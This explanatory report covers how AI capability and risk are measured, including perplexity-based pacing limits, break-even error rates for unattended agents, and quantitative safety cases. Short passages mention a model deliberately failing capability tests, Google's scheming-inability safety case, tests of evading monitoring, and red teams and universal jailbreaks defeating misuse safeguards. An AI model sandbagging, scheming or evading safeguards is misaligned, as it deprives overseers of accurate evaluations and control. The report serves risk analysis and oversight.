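Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit, mainly that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures Kaplan used, which pair OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the scale that merges many benchmarks.

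| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3, while a limit of 140 on the capability score would have stopped o3 and allowed GPT-4.5. Similarly, Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI's pretraining scores barely differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so a perplexity limit set just below GPT-4's level would have allowed nearly all of the progress in between.

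Kaplan also argues that developers could get around the limit with almost no downside. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, explains that changes to training could make the loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Because it gives every Z a probability of zero, its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable.

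A milder trick would be enough, such as making a model reserve 10% of its probability for a meaningless token. Every other probability would fall by a tenth, and the log-perplexity would rise by 0.105. A model at 0.76 would then score about 0.87, close to GPT-4.5, and the developer could quickly undo the change. A competent auditor would catch this. Larsen and colleagues worry more about cases in which nobody can say what counts as cheating, such as when a developer trains the model to predict several tokens at once or divides text into tokens in an unusual way.

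Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be riskier. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much a perplexity limit would slow progress, using 19 reasoning models with published weights released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov predicted each model's Epoch index from its log-perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, the index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open models overall. If this carried over to a limit on the leading companies, a year's progress would take about 1.9 years (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 2.9 years).

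Ivanov treats this as the largest slowdown a limit could produce, since companies would probably put more effort into everything the limit leaves out. The slowdown could also be larger, because reinforcement learning may stop producing gains without better pretrained models. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that further training could already turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite the limit. They still support the proposal, partly because even a temporary delay gives more time. Their main worry is that companies would keep discovering better algorithms without using them, and could then advance very quickly if the limit were lifted or someone broke it.

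Task scores avoid some of these problems. They include the effects of reinforcement learning, and they can measure the dangerous ability itself. But they are also easy to lower, because a developer can train the model to fail the test, and the model might fail deliberately. Scores also depend on the test setup. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in one setup and 99.9% in another, so a limit of 80% would class it differently depending on the setup. A developer can measure loss during pretraining and stop, but can measure final task scores only after the model is trained.

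Loss is hard to compare across companies because each measures it on its own data and in its own units, so currently only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could fix this fairly easily with a shared dataset. Loss also has a floor, because some text is unpredictable, so by Fogelson and colleagues' argument, cheaper models will eventually approach the leaders' loss, with or without a limit. A regulator relying on loss would have few companies to check at first but many later.

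According to Faisal, Kaplan wrote that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". This suggests that a low loss is good evidence that a model is capable and needs thorough testing, but a high loss should not excuse a model from testing. Kaplan supports sharing loss figures and would add a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the results. That combination would be harder to game than any one number, but it does not specify what score should trigger a halt.

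### When to use a system unattended

The decision to use a system depends on what its successes are worth and what its failures cost. Let B be the benefit of a success, L the loss from a failure and C the running cost per task. Using the system unattended pays when

B × p > L × (1 − p) + C

or, rearranged, when the error rate satisfies

1 − p < (B − C) / (B + L)

If the loss from a failure is much larger than the benefit of a success, the highest acceptable error rate is about (B − C) / L. Each tenfold increase in that loss then cuts the acceptable error rate by a factor of ten, for example raising the required success rate from 99% to 99.9%.

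Human review changes the sum. Suppose a review costs R per task and the reviewer misses a share m of the failures. When the reviewer catches a failure, a person does the task as they would have done without AI, so the failure costs nothing further. The expected gain per task is then

B × p − m × L × (1 − p) − C − R

Comparing this with the unattended case, review is worth paying for only when

L × (1 − p) × (1 − m) > R

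An assistant that drafts routine letters might save $10 of someone's time with each good letter, cost $50 in corrections and apologies for each bad letter that goes out, and cost $0.10 per letter to run. If no one reviews the letters, it needs a success rate of at least 83.5% to break even. An agent that decides on refunds might save $5 of staff time per request and cost $0.50 to run, but if a wrong decision costs $500 on average, it needs a success rate of at least 99.1%.

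In both cases, a review costs $2 and the reviewer misses one failure in ten, the rate safety engineers typically assume for a human operator. All of these amounts are invented. The table shows the expected gain per task.

| Success rate | Letters, unattended | Letters, reviewed | Refunds, unattended | Refunds, reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $3.90 | $6.40 | −$46.00 | −$3.00 |
| 99% | $9.30 | $7.75 | −$0.55 | $1.95 |
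| 99.9% | $9.84 | $7.89 | $4.00 | $2.45 |
| 99.99% | $9.89 | $7.90 | $4.45 | $2.49 |

The value of an extra nine depends on whether it changes the decision. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds only $0.54 per letter, because the company would already have stopped reviewing letters at 99%. For refunds, the same improvement lets the company stop reviewing, which raises its gain per request from $1.95 to $4.00. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% adds only another $0.45 per refund. So when a developer announces "ten times fewer errors", the improvement could be worth a lot to one customer and very little to another.

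Review is worth less when the reviewer misses errors. Xingyu Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, cites a study in which people overlooked some of language models' wrong answers, particularly on difficult questions. If the refund reviewer misses half of the failures instead of a tenth, the gain at 99% falls from $1.95 to −$0.05, and the company would do better without the agent. Reviewers may also get worse as the agent improves, because staying alert for one error in a thousand is hard.

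The company can choose which requests to review. If the agent succeeds 99% of the time and the reviewer misses a tenth of the failures, review saves money only on requests where a mistake would cost more than $222. At a 99.9% success rate, the threshold is $2,222. Sorting requests by the amount at stake could save more money than using a slightly better model, provided the agent can't be tricked about the amount.

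The comparison should also include people's mistakes. If staff would get 0.2% of refunds wrong, at the same cost per mistake, each request already carries an expected loss of $1. Measured against that baseline, the unattended agent at 99% yields a gain of $0.45 per request instead of a loss of $0.55.

This rule works for losses that a company can absorb and average out. It works badly when one failure could ruin the company or kill someone, or when many failures could happen at once, as they would if a customer posted a phrase online that makes the agent approve any refund. The loss also has to include harm to other people. Wrongly refusing a refund may cost the company nothing and the customer $500, so a company that counts only its own losses will set the limit too low.

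### Averages and individual users

The success rate in the rule is an average over all requests, and Zhao argues that it may describe few of the system's users. In software engineering, the mix of requests and conditions that a user brings is called an operational profile. Two people can run the same program and see very different failure rates because one of them triggers a fault more often. Zhao mentions work in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. A user who asked nine questions of the first kind for every one of the second would see a success rate of 87%, and a user with the opposite mix would see 59%.

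In another study that Zhao cites, changing a prompt's format without changing its meaning shifted the accuracy of one Llama 2 model by up to 76 percentage points. Users may also disagree about what counts as a failure.

An acceptable average can therefore hide a group that the system serves badly. Suppose that 95% of the refund agent's customers write in English and the agent gets 0.3% of their requests wrong, while the other 5% write in another language and it gets 8% of theirs wrong. The overall error rate is 0.69%, which is within the limit of 0.89%, and the company gains an average of $1.04 per request. But it loses an average of $35.90 per request from the smaller group. If it sent those requests to its staff instead, its overall average gain would rise to $2.84. That change would be both fairer and more profitable, but it would not be more profitable if the customers bore the cost of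 the mistakes.

Zhao proposes that developers state a claim about a particular population, service and type of failure. In the paper's invented example, a company should accept a support system for billing disputes only if the 95% upper confidence bound on serious failures is below 2.5% per conversation. Testing gives an estimate of 1.8% and an upper bound of 2.9%, so the company shouldn't accept the system, even though the estimate is below 2.5%. Twelve failures in 667 independent conversations would give roughly these figures. At the same failure rate, the company would need about 1,400 conversations to bring the bound below 2.5%.

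Making a separate claim for each group of customers requires more testing. By the rule of three, showing that the refund agent is within its limit takes about 340 requests without an error, so ten groups need about 3,400. If the test samples customers in proportion to group size, it needs about 6,800 requests to include 340 from a group that makes up 5% of customers. Zhao suggests borrowing information between similar groups, which helps only if they are in fact similar, and admits that nobody has yet validated the whole approach. For a small group with little data, the evidence may not support any claim, and the company would then have to keep a person in charge of those requests.

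## What measured rates can support in a safety case

A test result covers one kind of failure under one set of conditions, but a developer has to decide whether the whole system is safe enough to release. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and makers of cars, medical systems and military aircraft now write them too. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called them an "aspirational north star" for AI, but said it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

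### Claims, arguments and evidence

To build a safety case, developers split a top claim into narrower claims until each is specific enough to support with evidence. Each split needs an argument that the narrower claims together establish the broader one. Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed a framework of this kind for advanced AI in 2024. Researchers have since published templates and examples, and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) catalogues the types of claim, argument and evidence that developers can use.

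*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) contains a draft safety case with explicit probabilities. In the case, a fictional company wants to use an AI agent to write code for robots that work beside people. The top claim is that using the agent for three months has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm, defined as a loss of over $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty.

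| Source of harm | Highest acceptable probability |
|---|---|
| People misusing the agent | 1 in 20,000 |
| The agent's mistakes | 1 in 40,000 |
| The agent's scheming (secretly working against the company's aims) | 1 in 40,000 |
| Total | 1 in 10,000 |

The total probability can't exceed the sum of the parts, even if some scenarios fall under two headings, as long as every scenario falls under at least one. Scheming could cause harm through the robots' code or through the agent's direct actions on company systems. The draft allows the full 1 in 40,000 for the code alone, so any added risk from direct actions would put the total over the limit.

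Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they did not derive the 1 in 10,000 figure or assess how confident anyone should be in it. Nobody could test it directly either, because by the rule of three that would take about 30,000 three-month deployments without harm, or 7,500 years of use. The figure is a target for the engineers, who still need evidence for each part. For AI systems, that evidence usually has to show that the model cannot cause the harm, that safeguards would stop it, or that the model behaves reliably in the intended use.

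### "The model cannot do it"

In an inability argument, a developer claims that a model is too weak to cause a particular harm, even if someone tries to make it do so. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) applies this kind of argument to hacking. The developer lists the ways a model could help attackers, designs a test task to represent each one, chooses the test conditions, and links the results to the safety case's main claim.

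This argument depends on an upper bound on the model's success rate, from tests in which skilled people gave it good tools and many attempts. The bound has to be low enough for all attackers combined. If about 3,000 attempts in testing all fail, one attacker with 100 tries could still have up to a 10% chance of success, and 20 such attackers could have up to an 86% chance that at least one succeeds.

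Even a very low bound applies only to the test tasks. In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming because that would require both the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic understanding of its own situation, and Gemini had done too poorly on tests of these abilities. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and others judged the results to be moderate evidence that Gemini did badly on Google's tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked the abilities in real use. Google had also not ruled out that the model was deliberately underperforming.

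The reviewers also disputed that severe harm requires stealth. In 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Google had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers set their own financial threshold of $1 billion, which only the CrowdStrike failure meets. But one counterexample is enough to refute the argument, because a model that fails every stealth test could still cause severe harm without stealth.

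### "The safeguards hold"

When a model can help with serious harm, the developer has to argue that its safeguards will prevent this. Because attackers can retry, the developer needs to know how much effort an attack takes, how often attackers succeed within that effort, and how quickly it can respond when a safeguard fails.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a hypothetical developer could turn such measurements into an estimate of harm. Its top claim is that the assistant does not raise expected harm above a stated threshold. The attackers it considers are novices with less than $30,000, and an attempt counts only if they spend more than two weeks on it.

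Experts first write a set of harmful requests that such attackers would need answered. The developer then pays a red team to defeat the safeguards and get the answers. For each red-team member, the developer plots the number of requests answered against the time spent getting round the safeguards. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account after a ban, and the developer adds that time. The result is a function E(r), the extra time an attacker needs to get r requests answered.

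The developer then calculates

expected harm per year = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the average damage from a successful attempt, f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t. The safeguards change only p(t). If an attacker would send Q requests a day to an unprotected model, r requests take r/Q days. With safeguards, the attacker reaches the same chance of success later:

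p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

The developer calculates the expected harm with the safeguarded assistant and without any assistant, and the difference is the harm that the assistant adds.

The next table gives an example of this with invented numbers. Attackers make 50 attempts a year, a success causes $1 billion in damage, and anyone who completes all the steps has a 5% chance of success. The red team finds that the safeguards add 60 days.

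| Situation | Time needed | Attackers willing to spend that long | Successes per year | Expected damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI assistant | 200 days | 1% | 0.025 | $25 million |
| Unprotected assistant | 60 days | 20% | 0.5 | $500 million |
| Safeguarded assistant | 120 days | 4% | 0.1 | $100 million |

The safeguarded assistant adds $75 million of expected damage a year, compared with $475 million for the unprotected one. If the share of attackers who would persist for 120 days is 12% instead of 4%, the safeguarded assistant's added damage rises to $275 million, even though the red team's results are the same. Most of the inputs to Clymer and colleagues' method are judgements, like this estimate of attackers' persistence.

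| Input | Where the developer would get it |
|---|---|
| Time needed to get round the safeguards | Measured by the red team, then extrapolated |
| Time lost to account bans | Measured by a separate red team, with expert adjustments for illegal methods |
| Success with an unprotected model, and requests per day | Judged by experts, using tests of the model's capabilities |
| Success without AI | Judged by experts |
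| Attempts per year, damage per success, and time attackers will spend | Judged by experts |

The developer also has to respond in time. In the example, it keeps the red team working after release and promises to fix a dangerous weakness within a month. Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak, a method that gets any request past the safeguards. The risk took three months to exceed the threshold, so a one-month response was fast enough. That delay depends on example settings in which attackers need a long time to cause harm, and the simulation assumes that news of the jailbreak doesn't attract more attackers. If an attacker needed only a few days to cause harm, a one-month response would be too slow.

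Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with very uncertain inputs, but think an uncertain model is generally better than none. The model is most useful for comparing safeguards, because the number of attempts and the damage per success cancel out when the developer divides the result for one safeguard by the result for another. The developer still needs to estimate both quantities to compare a result with a fixed threshold.

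A measured failure rate also applies only where the safeguard is running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's filters did not cover these chats for eleven months. If a filter misses 1% of the harmful requests it checks, but a tenth of all harmful requests never reach it, then 10.9% get through. Testing the filter could not have revealed the gap in Anthropic's coverage, though the harm from it may have been small because contractors are probably much less likely than the public to be attackers.

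### "It behaves reliably in this use"

For a system that people use in good faith, the developer needs an upper bound on the failure rate and the number of occasions on which a failure would do harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) similarly combines how often a dangerous sequence of events begins, how likely it is to run to completion, and how much harm results.

Suppose a hospital group uses an AI assistant to draft prescriptions and separate software to check the doses. All the numbers in this example are invented.

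| Step | Value | Running result per year |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions drafted | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Share in which an error could seriously harm the patient | 0.5% | 10,000 hazardous prescriptions |
| Upper bound on the assistant's error rate for these | 0.1% | up to 10 errors |
| Chance that the checking software misses an error | 2% | up to 0.2 missed errors |

The hospitals should expect at most one missed error every five years. That is one per 10 million prescriptions, or about an 18% chance of at least one in a given year. The per-prescription figure sounds much safer, although it describes the same risk. If the hospitals doubled their use of the assistant, the expected number of missed errors would double, but the per-prescription figure would stay the same.

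The 0.1% bound could come from testing 3,000 hazardous cases without an error, but it would not apply separately to the most dangerous drugs. Suppose an error could kill the patient in 1% of hazardous prescriptions, or 100 a year. Only about 30 of the 3,000 test cases would involve such prescriptions, so the upper bound on their error rate would be about 10%. At that rate, ten potentially fatal errors a year could reach the software check.

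Multiplying upper bounds also lowers the guaranteed confidence. If two rates each have a 95% upper bound, the chance that at least one bound is wrong could be as high as 10%, so the product has a guaranteed confidence of only 90%.

### When safeguards share a weakness

The last step in the table assumes that the software misses 2% of the assistant's errors. Suppose that figure came from a test on doctors' errors, and that the assistant and the software use the same drug list. If mistakes in that list cause 30% of the assistant's errors, the software will miss all of those and perhaps 2% of the rest. That is 31.4% of the assistant's errors, which raises the expected number of missed errors from 0.2 to 3.1 a year.

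Improving the software's detection of the other errors would hardly help. Even if it missed only 0.2% of them, the total would still be 3.0 a year. Giving the software a separate, accurate drug list would bring the total back to about 0.2 a year.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* advises against multiplying the reliabilities of separate parts without evidence that they fail independently, and recommends limits that allow for dependence. If the developer knows nothing about how the two failures are related, the safe assumption is that the software misses all of the assistant's errors, up to ten a year. Barrett and colleagues list a similar problem in their robot case, where one argument works only if four properties have no failure in common.

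The developer could test the software on the assistant's own errors by provoking them with harder cases, since the assistant made none in the 3,000 cases it passed. If the software caught 30 out of 30 such errors, its miss rate would be at most about 10%, and the upper limit on missed errors would fall from ten a year to one. This assumes that errors on hard cases resemble the assistant's errors in normal use.

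### The dispute over numbers

Supporters of explicit probabilities argue that people can check them. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses estimates from a panel of experts and says that publishing specific numbers helps experts find exactly where they disagree. It points out that nuclear power and aviation also moved from verbal to numerical risk assessment. Forecasts can also be compared with events. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* gives the example of a model that predicts AI will increase the damage from cyberattacks tenfold. If reported damage doesn't change, the modellers know to review the model.

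Verbal ratings are much harder to check. In a 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic rated the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". That August, according to The Next Web, it raised its rating of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned AI from "very low" to "low". Readers can't tell whether the estimated risk doubled or grew a hundredfold. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute urged Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with numerical ones tied to risk.

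A formula can be useful even without numbers. According to the LessWrong post *AI hallucinating misleading information*, Anthropic divided the expected harm from misaligned AI into harm through eight listed pathways, harm through any other pathway, and harm that somebody deliberately engineers. The post objects that the argument about other pathways amounts to saying that the company tried its best to think of them. The formula makes this weakness easier to see because it gives the unlisted pathways their own term.

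Opponents reply that numerical scores can create false precision, particularly when people use them to compare different kinds of risk (*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, 2026). There is no relevant historical data from which to estimate the probability of losing control over AI. In their review of Google's case, Barrett, Bloomfield and others used verbal ratings because any probabilities would have been highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped.

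Specialists in safety cases have similar reservations. Diemert and Weber (2025), in *Certus*, write that numerical methods for stating confidence are attractive in principle, but that problems such as subjectivity have limited their use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies one of these methods to an AI case, but only to compare the strength of different parts. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes another option, which is to count how many of the listed doubts have been resolved. The robot case would score badly, since 17 of its 18 doubts were unresolved. But the count treats all doubts equally, so a developer could improve the score by listing and resolving trivial ones.

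Stating the failure rate separately from the confidence in it resolves part of the disagreement. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) gives the example of "95% confidence that the reliability is better than three nines", which is what 3,000 error-free trials support. That 95% accounts only for luck in the test, not for the possibility that the test was unrealistic or the argument wrong, which can matter much more. Suppose the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000 if a safety case's argument is right and 10% if it is wrong, and there is a 1% chance that it is wrong. The overall chance of disaster is then about 1 in 900, and nearly all of it comes from the possible mistake. Making the 1 in 10,000 figure ten times smaller would hardly change the result. This is a good reason to distrust very small probabilities in AI safety cases, although the argument itself depends on putting numbers on the risks.

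Feakins and colleagues object to relying so heavily on tests at release, whether or not the results are numerical. They point out that aircraft are safe because engineers reduced the dangers throughout development, not because they didn't crash when tested. British safety law requires companies to reduce risks until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth, so meeting a numerical limit may not be enough. They also note that multiplying probability by severity doesn't work for human extinction, because if the severity is infinite, even a negligible probability makes the expected harm infinite.

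Regulators have not settled what measured rates can support in a safety case. The EU's AI Act, like the IEC, defines risk by probability and severity, but Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, found no official method for calculating it. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists defining acceptable risks and independently verifying safety claims among the gaps in regulation. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has said that nobody yet knows the best way to write safety cases for advanced AI.

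Gasiola and colleagues warn that companies could exploit this freedom through what they call "risk hacking". A company could report the risk per interaction instead of per year, or use the lower end of a confidence interval instead of the upper. It could also collect very little data and assign zero probability to harms it has not observed. Gasiola and colleagues read the Act as putting severity first, so that a low probability would not make the most serious harms acceptable, and they recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations.

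For the hospital assistant, that could mean publishing the yearly and per-prescription figures, both with and without the assumption that the two safeguards fail independently. The upper limit would be 0.2 missed errors a year with that assumption and 10 without it. A regulator could see from this gap that the most useful next test is to measure how well the software catches the assistant's own errors.
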